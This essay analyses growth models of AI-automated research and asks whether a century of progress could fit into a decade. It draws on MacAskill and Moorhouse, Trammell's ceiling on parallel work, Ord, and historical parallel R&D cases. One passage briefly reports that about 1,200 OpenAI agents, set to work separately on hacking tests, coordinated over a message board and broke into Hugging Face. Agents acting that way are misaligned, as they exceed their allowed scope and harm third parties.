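MacAskill and Moorhouse take their values from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who found that between 1930 and 2015 research effort grew by about 4% a year while technology improved at a fairly steady rate. Bloom and colleagues estimate the difficulty exponent β at 3.1 if the parallelisation exponent λ is 1, and at 2.4 if λ is 3/4. Both pairs of values give nearly the same long-run growth, about 1.25% to 1.3% a year, because growth depends only on the ratio of λ to β. The historical trend therefore can't determine λ by itself.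 MacAskill and Moorhouse describe 3/4 as an assumption and say that λ is hard to estimate for the whole economy.

MacAskill and Moorhouse project the growth of research input using what they call a conservative scenario. It begins when AI systems contribute as much to research as all human researchers together. The scenario assumes that by then AI companies can no longer make their training runs larger, and that there is no software intelligence explosion. Better algorithms still multiply the research done on each chip by 2.5 every year, and the computing power available to run AI doubles every year. Research input therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. The trends they describe from the time of writing were faster, at 25-fold a year or more. In a revised version, they add that larger training runs might soon bring much smaller improvements. They also explain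 that they expect only part of the available AI to do research.

A fivefold yearly increase corresponds to a continuous growth rate of ln 5, or 1.61. The long-run formula then gives

g_A = 0.75 × 1.61 / 2.4 = 0.50

which means that technology eventually grows by about 65% a year. It takes five or six years to get close to that rate, because research input starts from its ordinary level. Solving the equation for each year gives the following path.

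| Years since AI matched human researchers | Research input | Level of technology | Equivalent progress at 1.25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 times | 1.02 times | 2 years |
| 3 | 125 times | 1.3 times | 22 years |
| 5 | 3,125 times | 2.8 times | 82 years |
| 7 | 78,000 times | 7.3 times | 160 years |
| 10 | 9.8 million times | 33 times | 280 years |

MacAskill and Moorhouse report a somewhat larger rise in TFP, about 50-fold, which equals more than 300 years of progress at the old rate. Updating technology only once a year, using the research input at the end of each year, gives almost exactly their figure, whereas the table lets technology and research input grow continuously. The difference hardly matters for their claim, since the first century's worth of progress takes about five and a half years.

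Compressing a century of progress into a decade also requires much less research input than there is in this scenario. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that research input would have to grow at least 600-fold, doubling roughly every year. With continuous growth, the required increase is about 2,700-fold, still far below this scenario's ten-million-fold increase.

### Allowing for physical experiments

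This calculation treats research as if it consisted entirely of thinking, which MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge. To correct for it, they divide research input into cognitive labour, C, and physical labour and equipment, P:

S = C^0.7 · P^0.3

The exponents come from American statistics in which labour accounts for about 70% of research spending. If P does not grow, C must grow about 43% faster (1/0.7) to sustain the same pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase in AI research effort from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. With the fivefold yearly growth of their conservative scenario and no additional laboratories, there would still be about 170 years of progress in the decade.

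But the formula makes it very easy to replace experiments with thinking. Under it, a laboratory that lost half its equipment could make up for the loss with 35% more thinking. Multiplying the inputs sets the substitution parameter, ρ, to zero, so a shortage of equipment never puts a ceiling on research. When ρ is below zero, there is a ceiling that no amount of thinking can raise. Growiec and colleagues estimate ρ at between about −0.43 and −0.25, and Jones works with −1. The next table uses the same shares of 70% and 30% and the same λ and β, but with unlimited thinking from the first day.

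| ρ | Highest initial speedup with today's laboratories | Most progress possible in ten years, at the old rate | Physical inputs needed throughout the decade for a century of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 37 times | 84 years | 2 times today's |
| −0.43 | 8 times | 42 years | 15 times today's |
| −1 | 2.5 times | 19 years | 74 times today's |

With today's laboratories, none of the three values allows a century of progress in a decade, though the two milder ones allow several decades' worth. Whether the forecast holds depends on how quickly physical research can expand.

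MacAskill and Moorhouse expect physical inputs to expand a great deal, particularly once robots can do the work. In one of their illustrations, automated factories double in number about every two and a half years, and in another, a robot earns back its price in less than six months. A fifteenfold increase in physical inputs is about four doublings, which would take about two years at the faster pace and a decade at the slower one, too late for the new laboratories to help much within the decade. More laboratories also wouldn't reduce the number of experiments that must run in sequence.

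They also argue that overall progress is an average over all fields, so the slowest ones cannot hold it back. Mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and simulation-heavy parts of biology might advance far enough to make up for no progress in medicine or particle physics. If half of progress, weighted by importance, came from fields that did not speed up, the other fields would have to move 19 times as fast for the average to reach ten times the original pace. In a footnote they warn that such averages do not translate directly into TFP, because an industry that becomes much more productive can shrink as a share of the economy.

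The averaging argument depends heavily on its weights. MacAskill said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI seemed set to master mathematics, but that he did not know how much this would change the world, perhaps less than the atomic bomb did. The argument is therefore more convincing as a forecast of rapid intellectual progress than of a century's worth of new medicines and machines.

### Far beyond the evidence for λ

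The number of researchers, adjusted for their effectiveness, grew about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply a value of λ chosen for that period to a ten-million-fold increase in ten years. Trammell finds it implausible that each doubling of the number of researchers would keep speeding up progress by the same proportion, however many there already were.

Choosing a different λ does little to answer this objection. If λ is 1 and β is 3.1, the conservative scenario produces about 320 years of progress in a decade instead of 280. If λ is 1/2 and β is adjusted to match the historical growth rate, it produces about 220. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a study by Ekerdt and Wu which suggests that λ might be closer to 1 for AI. The study attributes about half of the apparent loss from adding researchers to the most able people having gone into research first. Copies of an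 AI system would not become less able as their number grew. This supports a higher λ, but it doesn't show that any constant λ can describe such a large increase.

They address that problem most directly in the footnote with the logarithmic curve. If AI researchers take the most easily divided tasks first, each further group finds work that is harder to divide, until newcomers have almost nothing useful to do and progress has to wait for experiments that run in sequence. The curve gives a speedup of only about 13 times, so MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear, especially once ideas also become harder to find.

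The result depends heavily on the curve. With the difficulty exponent back at 2.4 and initial growth of 1.25% a year, the conservative scenario produces about 38 years of progress in ten. That is still a historic acceleration, but far less than a century of progress.

In the main text, MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on a safety margin, since even their conservative scenario supplies a thousand times as much research effort as they think necessary after allowing for physical experiments. This is a good answer if the standard equation holds, but the margin helps very little if the logarithmic curve holds. In their aggressive scenario, research input grows 25-fold a year and ends the decade ten million times larger than in the conservative one, but under the logarithmic curve this raises the total only from 38 years of progress to 53.

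The logarithmic curve also has a serious defect. With the settings they use, progress would stop altogether if research input fell to about a quarter of its present level. But the world had fewer researchers than that a few decades ago, and technology was advancing steadily. The curve can therefore only be a guess about what happens above today's level of research, where no historical data exist to support either version.

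### Limits that both forecasts accept

Neither forecast includes the prediction Kelly attacked, that the world will change the day after powerful AI appears. Amodei is "very skeptical" of a century of progress in a single year. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a lag of a few years before additional research produces new technology, but they expect this to delay the fast decade, not prevent it.

They also expect less explosive progress where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development and high-energy physics. On 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that AI might invent thousands of excellent drugs that would still have to go through human trials and approval. He added that people might reach the end of the decade without knowing what a good diet is. An ideal trial of how eating habits early in life affect life expectancy would take about 70 years.

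The same difficulty applies to the most ambitious part of Amodei's forecast, a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years. He admits that researchers might achieve this within his 5 to 10 years without being able to tell. He thinks that to test treatments quickly, they would most need reliable biological markers of ageing, measurements that change within months and predict how long a person will live. But showing that the markers predict lifespan could itself require following people for decades.

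## The view that the outcome depends on how fast parallel working improves

MacAskill and Moorhouse's two curves stay the same however advanced technology becomes, but Trammell thinks the relationship they describe changes as technology improves. He argues that there is a limit at any moment on how much research can usefully go on at once, and that better tools raise this limit. He still thinks that automating research will probably bring a technological explosion, but he considers the usual argument for expecting one incomplete, especially as a guide to timing, because it leaves out how fast the limit rises. He makes this argument in a July 2026 report for the research organisation Epoch AI and in a paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*.

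The criticism also applies to his own earlier work. In his post *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, he lists studies of automated research that rely on the standard equation, including his survey with the economist Anton Korinek and several studies by Tom Davidson, who models explosive AI progress at the research organisation Forethought.

### Why a second team may add little

A manufacturer who doubles all labour, machines and land can at least double output by building a second, identical factory. Doubling the inputs to research does not guarantee twice the progress. If two teams do the same work, they produce the same blueprint twice, and the second copy is worth almost nothing because everyone can already use the first. A second team speeds up progress only if it can find a different useful task, do it at the same time and combine its results with the first team's.

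Exact duplication is the worst case, because a rival team that tries a different approach provides insurance when nobody knows which one will work. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, modelled how many competing projects the US Air Force should run. But this insurance does not let anyone start a later stage of the work before an earlier one has finished.

Trammell's robot factory, where engineers need several rounds of improvements, shows why that matters. Suppose that doubling its productivity now takes five years. Under the standard equation, with the parallelisation exponent λ at 0.75, the doubling would take ten minutes if about 17 million times as many engineers joined the team. But if, with today's tools, at most 100 times as many engineers can contribute, the work goes at most 32 times as fast, and the doubling takes about two months even if billions of engineers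 are available.

Better tools could ease this limit. An accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at the same time, and better robots might rebuild the whole factory quickly. But engineers would first have to develop both.

### Whichever is scarcer

Trammell uses "parallelisation technology" for everything that helps people or machines divide research, carry out and coordinate the parts, and combine the results. One of his examples is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that a single project can use more computing power at once. Effective research input then equals the smaller of the raw research input and the amount that parallelisation technology can put to use. In the terms of Jones's model, the substitution parameter ρ between the two is minus infinity.

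Trammell thinks research input has usually been scarcer than the ability to use it in parallel, because the means of working together improved fast enough to keep up. Automating research could reverse this, since the supply of researchers might grow far faster than it ever has.

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, research input grows fivefold a year. The next table uses this scenario to show what is at stake. It keeps the standard equation but adds a ceiling that stays fixed for the whole decade.

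| Most research input that the world can use at once | Progress in ten years, at the old rate |
|---|---|
| 10 times today's | about 30 years |
| 100 times today's | about 70 years |
| 1,000 times today's | about 120 years |
| No ceiling | about 280 years |

A century of progress requires a ceiling of about 400 times today's research input. That is less than the 2,700-fold increase calculated earlier for steady growth, because here research input reaches the ceiling within four years and stays there. A fixed ceiling is also pessimistic. If the ceiling starts at 100 times today's input and rises in proportion to technology, the decade brings nearly 90 years of progress instead of 70.

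The scenario's huge surplus of AI researchers therefore doesn't overcome this kind of limit. If the world can use only a thousand times today's research input, raising input from that level to ten million times today's adds nothing. On the logarithmic curve, by contrast, each extra researcher still adds a little.

### When progress keeps accelerating

So far the supply of researchers has grown independently of research progress. In a software intelligence explosion, progress creates more researchers. Suppose A now stands for the efficiency of AI software, and the stock of computers stays fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so research input S grows in proportion to A.

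The mathematics below is a simplification, not Trammell's own model. Suppose the ceiling on usable research grows as A^π, and that research input starts exactly at the ceiling. The exponent π measures how much better parallel working becomes as technology advances. At π = 1, a doubling of A also doubles the amount of research that can usefully go on at once, while at π = 0 the ceiling never moves. Usable research grows as the slower of A and A^π, which is A^min(1,π). Putting this into the standard equation, with difficulty exponent β, gives

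growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ·min(1,π) − β)

If the exponent on the right is positive, each improvement makes the next one come faster. There are three cases.

- If π is at least 1, the ceiling never holds anyone back. The exponent is λ − β, as in the usual model, and progress accelerates whenever λ is larger than β.
- If π is below 1 but above β/λ, the exponent is λπ − β. It is still positive but smaller, so progress accelerates more slowly.
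- If π equals β/λ, the exponent is zero. Better parallel working exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and A grows at a constant rate.

Trammell describes the slower explosion as the case where parallelisation technology improves faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research input grows. The simplified equation gives the same condition if one measures the frontier by the amount of research needed to keep it advancing at a steady rate, an amount proportional to A^(β/λ).

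*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 for AI software, which gives β/λ = 0.72. It starts from the recent pace, at which software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. The table keeps the length of the first doubling the same in every row and changes only π.

| π | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time until software is 1,000 times as efficient |
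|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1.5 months | 12 days | 18 months |
| 0.85 | 2.7 months | 1.5 months | 27 months |
| 0.72 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| 0.5 | 11 months | 31 months | 12 years |

In the top row, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, as Chan and colleagues report. At π = 0.85, reaching that speed takes nearly three years. At π = 0.72, progress never becomes that fast, although doubling every 4.5 months is still very fast compared with any other technology.

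The last row is below the range of the three cases. Software keeps improving indefinitely, but each doubling takes about 24% longer than the one before. If the ceiling did not rise at all, each doubling would take about twice as long as the last. An explosion of this kind would slow down even though AI systems did all the research and the usual model predicted acceleration.

The values from Chan and colleagues are uncertain, and λ = 1.40 looks odd because it implies that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work should make the gain less than double. Chan and colleagues warn that the underlying estimates come from years when computing power was also growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more hardware. The break-even value of π depends only on the ratio of β to λ. If the true ratio is 0.9, a ceiling that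 rises as A^0.85 is too slow to sustain acceleration. If β is larger than λ, there is no explosion at any value of π. Trammell likewise notes that his argument adds a condition to the usual one and does not replace it.

Slightly loosening the rule that only the scarcer input counts, to allow for extra researchers finding something useful to do, does not change the three cases. At ρ = −1, with equal weights, even unlimited researchers can raise effective research input to no more than twice what the ceiling allows, which speeds everything up but leaves the exponent unchanged. At ρ = 0, where plenty of one input can always make up for a lack of the other, effective input grows as A^((1+π)/2), and the break-even value of π falls from 0.72 to 0.44. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether adding researchers can keep making up for poor means of working together or eventually stops helping.

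### What sets the ceiling

Trammell considers whether AI researchers could avoid running experiments in sequence by buying enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result. Even if each parameter in a model were a single bit, a model with ten trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of ten trillion possible versions. A device that stored them all with today's technology would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore cannot replace all learning with brute search, but they don't need to search every version. The number of possible models doesn't show how much of a sequence of experiments a broad but well-chosen search could replace, which is the practical question.

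He gives two reasons for the ceiling in AI research. One is serial depth. Some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones to finish. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but shortening each run requires faster chips or some other technical advance. The other reason is coordination, since only a finite number of AI researchers can work together productively at any moment.

Trammell expects that the change from human to machine researchers could bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together, because copies of an AI system share knowledge so easily. AI agents have already coordinated on a large scale without anyone planning it. Chan and colleagues recount that OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to work separately on tests of their hacking ability, but the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. This was not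 research, and it does not show how much the last few hundred agents added, but it suggests that a thousand agents can coordinate without long preparation.

The simplified equation can show the effect of such a jump. If the ceiling is ten times the research input available when AI takes over, and the other values from Chan and colleagues stay the same, progress accelerates as in the usual model until the number of AI researchers catches up with the ceiling.

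- At π = 0.85, they catch up only when software is about 4.6 million times as efficient as at the start. Progress may well have run into other limits by then.
- At π = 0.72, they catch up when it is about 3,900 times as efficient. From then on, progress continues steadily at 25 times its original speed.
- At π = 0.5, they catch up at 100 times. The speed of progress peaks at six times the original and then declines, returning to its original level about three years after the start.

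Even in the last of these, software becomes about 33,000 times as efficient before progress returns to its original speed. So over the first few years, the ceiling's starting height can matter more than how fast it rises. Trammell focuses on the rise because he asks whether acceleration can continue indefinitely. A government wondering how much could change within three years would also want to know the starting height.

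The jump is in coordination, however, and does not reduce serial depth. A three-month training run still takes three months however well the agents share their notes. Research that is waiting for such runs, or for mice to grow old, will gain little from even perfect teamwork. The size of the jump therefore depends on which of the two limits a given field reaches first, and Trammell does not try to settle which.

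Raising the ceiling is also a research problem, which he says is subject to the same constraints as any other. The simplified equation leaves this out because it treats π as a fixed by-product of general progress. In practice, a laboratory with more AI researchers than it could use would have good reason to assign the surplus to finding better ways of dividing research. That could raise π above anything seen before. But this work may also depend on slow trials, since the only sure test of a new way to organise a million agents is to try it on a real project.

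### Better researchers instead of more of them

The ceiling applies to the number of researchers who can work at once. Trammell lists ways automation could speed up research without adding to that number. Each AI system could become more intelligent, and in particular could develop better "research taste", the judgement about which experiments are worth running, much faster than people can. Better judgement reduces the waiting, because a researcher who picks the right experiment in the second round does not need rounds three to six.

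AI researchers could also become more varied. At present, copies of one model tend to share the same biases, which Trammell calls a severe limitation. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because artificial networks are much easier to alter than brains. More variety would make coordination harder than it is among identical copies, because team members could assume less about what the others know and how they will proceed.

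His remaining example is that AI models will presumably not leave a laboratory to found a competitor, which some growth models suggest would help technological development tremendously. It is hard to be confident in this benefit, because people who change employers also carry useful ideas between companies.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work requires, distinguishes more sharply between the number of AI systems and their speed. It claims that producing new insights is "fundamentally serial", so more copies of an AI system would not help to invent a new architecture or training method. A system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could still do a year of this thinking in a few days. The claim that extra copies add nothing comes from the paper's model rather than from measurement, and Trammell's example of Einstein and Bohr is a reason to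 doubt it. The point about speed still holds for the reasoning itself, though not for the experiments along the way.

These channels matter because many models of an intelligence explosion leave them out. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that models in which A stands for the efficiency of software describe a "labour explosion", where a given level of ability becomes cheaper to run but researchers do not become cleverer. Trammell's objection is strongest against such models, because a ceiling on parallel work makes extra labour useless. Chan and colleagues note that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. If that is right, forecasts based on labour alone could underestimate the effect of rising ability while overestimating the effect of rising numbers of researchers.

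### Why an explosion needs shorter rounds

The simplified equation limits how fast research can go with today's technology, but this limit rises as A grows, so research can eventually reach any speed. If π is above β/λ, the growth rate rises without limit. With π at 1 or more and the values from Chan and colleagues, the twentieth doubling of software efficiency would take 19 hours. All the later doublings together would take less than four days, so efficiency would reach infinity about 19 months after the start.

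Ord shows what is wrong with such a result by studying the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. Efficiency can reach infinity by a fixed date only if infinitely many generations pass before then, so the generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough to have a finite sum. Times of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on add up to 4 years. Times of 1 year, half a year, a third of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so efficiency never becomes infinite. The same is true if the generation time has any minimum, however short, no matter how much each generation improves efficiency.

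Here the wait for experiments counts as time in the mathematics, and no improvement in parallel working can make up for it. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Chan and colleagues note that training runs for the most advanced models can currently take three months or more, though developers can also improve an existing model repeatedly without training a new one from scratch.

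A minimum generation time still allows extremely fast progress. In one of Ord's examples, each round adds the square of the present level. Starting from 2, the level rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and then to more than three million after the fourth round. If each round took three months, this would take a year. Ord concludes that when growth happens in rounds, the normal result is growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't become infinite in a finite time. His argument therefore rules out a literal singularity but gives no reason to expect slow progress. In practice, the speed depends on how much each round achieves. Rounds could achieve less than in this example, and diminishing returns could make later rounds add less than earlier ones.

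### How other researchers have responded

Davidson is one of more than 20 co-authors of the paper by Chan and colleagues, which accepts part of Trammell's criticism. In their supplementary material, they cite Trammell's warning that the standard models may fail at extremely large amounts of research labour. Economists have checked these models against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates that an intelligence explosion could produce. Chan and colleagues also share Trammell's objection that the models imply infinite labour would bring infinite progress in a finite time.

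Despite this criticism, they still use the standard equation to estimate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, provided that no other bottleneck emerges. They also say that direct evidence is lacking on how far slow processes such as training runs would hold progress back. Their estimate thus depends on Trammell's ceiling not limiting progress while the number of AI researchers grows 360-fold, or about eight and a half doublings. If there is initially room for ten times the research input, as in the example above, this condition is met when π is at least about 0.6, but if there is no spare room, it is met only when π is at least 1. Their forecast is therefore possible under Trammell's argument, but it depends on π and the initial room for more research input, neither of which they estimate.

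Trammell takes a similar position in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 paper he wrote with eight other economists on how AI may accelerate AI research. Two of his co-authors summarise it in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI. They list several reasons why an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

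### Why history does not reveal the ceiling

Trammell says that how quickly parallel working can improve has "barely been studied". The growth records that economists use to estimate λ and β are little help in estimating π. If researchers were the scarcer input throughout the past century, as Trammell believes, the ceiling was always above the number of researchers at work. The record of progress would look the same whether the ceiling was twice that number or a million times it, and whether it rose quickly or hardly at all.

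If the ceiling did sometimes hold research back, its effect would be hard to separate from the others. When adding researchers to a field brings less and less progress, the field may have run out of ways to divide the work or used up its easy ideas. In most historical data both happen together, because the number of researchers and the level of technology have risen side by side. Trammell therefore proposes controlled tests in which larger and larger groups of AI agents work on the same problem for the same length of time.

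Until someone has run such tests, the values of π in the tables above are only illustrations. Results from AI research might not apply to other fields. Better tools might let a million agents work in parallel on software, but in medicine most of those agents could be left waiting for the same few patients. An estimate of the ceiling for technology as a whole would have to combine fields with very different limits, and nobody has estimated the ceiling for even one field.

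## When trials can run side by side instead of in sequence

The number of rounds a project takes is partly a choice. A laboratory with enough money may run all its trials at once and have its answer after one round, while a poorer one would run a few and use the results to decide whether to continue. Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, were studying this tradeoff between money and time by the 1950s. How much time a laboratory can save by spending more depends mainly on whether later trials need the results of earlier ones.

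### Attempts that do not depend on one another

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and the outcome of one attempt does not affect the chances of the others. The probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds is then

1 − (1 − p)^N

Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, gives the example of ten approaches that each have a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 89%, whether a laboratory runs them all in one period or over ten. Running all ten at once always costs ten units of money. Running them one at a time and stopping at the first success costs about 4.5 units and takes about 4.5 periods on average. Running them in two groups of five, and the second group only if the first fails, costs an average of 6.6 units and takes an average of 1.3 periods.

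In a case like this, the only benefit of working in sequence is that it saves money. A laboratory with enough money could run all its trials at once and finish in the time of one, even if the odds were much worse. At a 1% chance per attempt, 459 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success. Some famous searches were at least partly like this. Thomas Edison is said to have tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his electric lamp, and the chemical company DuPont made 81 different compounds in 1934 on the way to nylon.

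The formula is too optimistic when attempts share a weakness. If there is a 20% chance that every approach rests on the same mistaken assumption, no number of attempts can raise the chance of success above 80%. This could be a serious problem for automated research as long as copies of one AI model share the same biases. Researchers who choose their attempts independently also repeat one another. In a later simulation by Scherer, 100 darts were thrown at random at a board with 100 targets, and about 36 hit a target that had already been hit.

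### Nelson's fighter and Scherer's reply

Nelson advised the Air Force to run parallel projects when it wants a large technical advance, cannot tell which design is best, and can build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. He illustrated this in a 1961 article with an example that Scherer's *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011) returns to. A prototype of a new fighter costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of proving to be a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it is a poor design, which takes another $100 million and 50 months.

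Scherer objected that Nelson had compared only plans that build all their prototypes at the same time. The Air Force could also build one, drop it if the design was poor, and try another. The table adds Scherer's three-stage version of this plan and two mixed plans calculated from the same figures.

| Plan | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months |
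| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months |
| One at a time, up to three | $80 million | 66 months |
| Two at once, then two more if both are poor | $84 million | 51 months |
| Three at once, then three more if all are poor | $89 million | 46 months |

Building two prototypes at once is quicker and cheaper than building only one. The second costs $10 million, but it raises the chance of finding a good design from 40% to 64%, which saves an average of $12 million in later development. Building more than two at once saves more time but raises the total cost. Nelson assumed that the Air Force would pay $1 million to save a month, and at that price three at once was the best of the plans he considered. Building one at a time is the cheapest plan in the table and also the slowest. It is better than building two at once only if a month's delay costs less than about $500,000.

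The mixed plans do better than their purely parallel versions. Building two prototypes followed by two more costs about $4 million less than building two alone, and adds only about nine days on average. Building three followed by three more is slightly cheaper and slightly faster than building three alone, because starting again with new designs is usually better than finishing a poor design.

Scherer found a similar pattern in a larger calculation that resembles the early search for drugs. Each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and a success brings in $25,000 a year. If all the trials must run in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, with a 66% chance of success. If they can be spread over two years, the best plan allows for up to 174 trials, with an 83% chance of success, and the search lasts 1.4 years on average. A second round raises profits a good deal,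 but a third or fourth adds very little. The most profitable number of trials to run at once increases with the value of a success.

General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Scherer thinks he meant overheads, which add up for as long as a project lasts. Schriever's claim may hold for a badly delayed project, but the table shows that finishing sooner costs more once the cheap ways to save time are used up.

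These calculations assume that a failed trial doesn't help in designing the next one. When failures do help, Scherer finds a stronger case for running trials in sequence. The case for parallel trials is stronger when teams working at the same time share ideas, or when several different successes would each be worth having.

### Trials that build on one another

In some searches, each result narrows the choice for the next trial. For example, a researcher might want the lowest dose that works out of 1,024 doses arranged in order, knowing that the highest one works. Each test shows whether a given dose is enough. With one test per round, the researcher tries a dose near the middle of the remaining range, discards half the possibilities each round, and finds the answer after ten rounds. Three tests per round divide the remaining possibilities into four groups and show which one contains the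 answer, so five rounds are enough.

| Rounds | Tests in each round | Tests in all | Extra tests for each round saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 or 10 | 28 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 34 |
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 961 |

Reducing the number of rounds costs very little at first but becomes very expensive as the number approaches one. If a test costs $1,000 and a round takes a month, going from ten months to five costs an extra $5,000, and going from two months to one costs an extra $961,000. A single round is so expensive because the researcher must pay for every test that an earlier result would have made unnecessary.

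The same arithmetic shows how little a long search speeds up when more tests run at once. With k tests in each round, the number of possibilities shrinks by a factor of k + 1, so the speed of the search grows with the logarithm of k + 1. A laboratory that runs 1,023 tests at a time is ten times as fast as one that runs them one at a time. Under the standard growth equation, with a parallelisation exponent of 0.75, it would be about 180 times as fast. The speed of this search therefore follows a logarithmic curve like the one MacAskill tried in a footnote. But this applies to a single search, and a laboratory with a thousand unrelated searches could still run them all side by side.

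The example exaggerates how many extra tests parallel work requires if the possibilities have no useful order. Suppose only one of 1,024 unrelated compounds works. Each test then rules out a single compound, and a researcher who tests them one by one needs about 512 tests on average, so testing them all at once takes only about twice as many. Noisy results also favour larger rounds, because a researcher who halves the range based on one wrong result will spend every later round searching the wrong half. Repeating each test several times within the round guards against this without adding rounds.

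Running trials in parallel is harder than it looks if nobody can list the possibilities at the start. In OpenAI's protein project, for instance, some reagents first appeared in GPT-5's design for the second round, so a larger first round would not have included them.

### Separable and interacting improvements

Whether improvements have to come one after another depends on how they combine. Suppose a chemist is considering ten changes to a recipe, each of which can be made or left out, so there are 1,024 possible recipes. If each change has the same effect regardless of the others, the improvements are separable. The chemist can test the original recipe and each change by itself in one round of 11 trials, then adopt all the changes that helped. If the effect of one change depends on the others, the improvements interact, and testing each one alone can give the wrong answer. For example, an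 ingredient may be useless at the original acidity but very valuable at another.

One round can be enough even when changes interact. If changes affect one another only in pairs, the chemist can add all 45 pairs to the first round, and the resulting 56 trials are enough to work out the best recipe, as long as the measurements are accurate. If any combination may have an effect that the other trials don't predict, the chemist must test all 1,024 recipes to guarantee finding the best one in a single round. With thirty changes instead of ten, separable improvements would need 31 trials and pairwise interactions 466. Unrestricted interactions would need more than a billion, so working in rounds would be the only practical method.

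Engineering projects include both trials that can run side by side and trials that must run in sequence. *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (Klein 1962) draws mainly on about fifty RAND case studies of military projects. Missile engineers learned a surprising amount from cheap tests of separate parts, by firing engines on the ground and running guidance systems on sleds. But they could not predict exactly how a whole missile would work without assembling it and testing it several times. Of six fighter aircraft that RAND studied, four ended up with different engines from those planned, and five needed extensive changes to the airframe.

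Making equipment reliable took especially many rounds of testing. Engineers ran a device until it broke, corrected the main causes and ran it again under harsher conditions. All but two of a dozen airborne radars cost several times as much after the first full-scale test as before it. Running more copies at once would have revealed more faults in each round, but not the faults that later repairs introduced or those that appeared only once the device lasted longer.

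Klein's evidence also supports parallel work at an early stage. A preliminary model of a jet engine cost perhaps $5 to $15 million, against more than $150 million for full development, and it allowed much better predictions than a design on paper. Engineers could usually tell which engines would be good after a third to a half of the money had been spent. Nelson recommends building several prototypes in this situation. But Klein's cases come mostly from ambitious weapons projects, and the balance between separate and interacting parts may be quite different in biology.

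These cases also qualify Amodei's belief that most discoveries do not depend on one another. Even independent discoveries can interact when someone tries to combine them in a treatment or a machine.

### Four routes to an atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, shows what a government could buy when it cared far more about time than money. A bomb needed either uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235 or the new element plutonium. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), the scientists in charge had four processes to choose from in May 1942. Three separated uranium isotopes, by gaseous diffusion, centrifuges or electromagnets, and the fourth made plutonium in a nuclear reactor, then known as a pile. They could not pick a winner, so they recommended pushing all four towards production. (Scherer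 counts five approaches, each expected to cost about $100 million.)

In November the project's leaders cancelled the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing from vibration, and decided to take the other three methods to full scale without pilot plants. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held that "time was more valuable than money." The project had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war.

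Part of this money was spent in case some routes failed. The gaseous diffusion plant lacked a workable barrier, the porous material that does the separating, until the winter of 1944–45, and the electromagnetic plant produced far less than planned. But the routes were also useful in combination. Groves revived thermal diffusion, a method the project had earlier passed over, and the electromagnetic plant further enriched the slightly enriched uranium from the thermal and gaseous diffusion plants. The formula for independent attempts leaves out this benefit because it treats each attempt as a success or a failure on its own.

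Skipping the pilot plants moved some of the testing they would have provided into the finished plant, where mistakes were more expensive. When the first electromagnetic units started up in late 1943, vacuum tanks leaked, welds failed and the magnet coils shorted out. Groves shut the first set down and had its coils sent back to the manufacturer. The first four sets did not run together until April 1944, four months late. Even so, skipping the pilot plants may have saved time overall.

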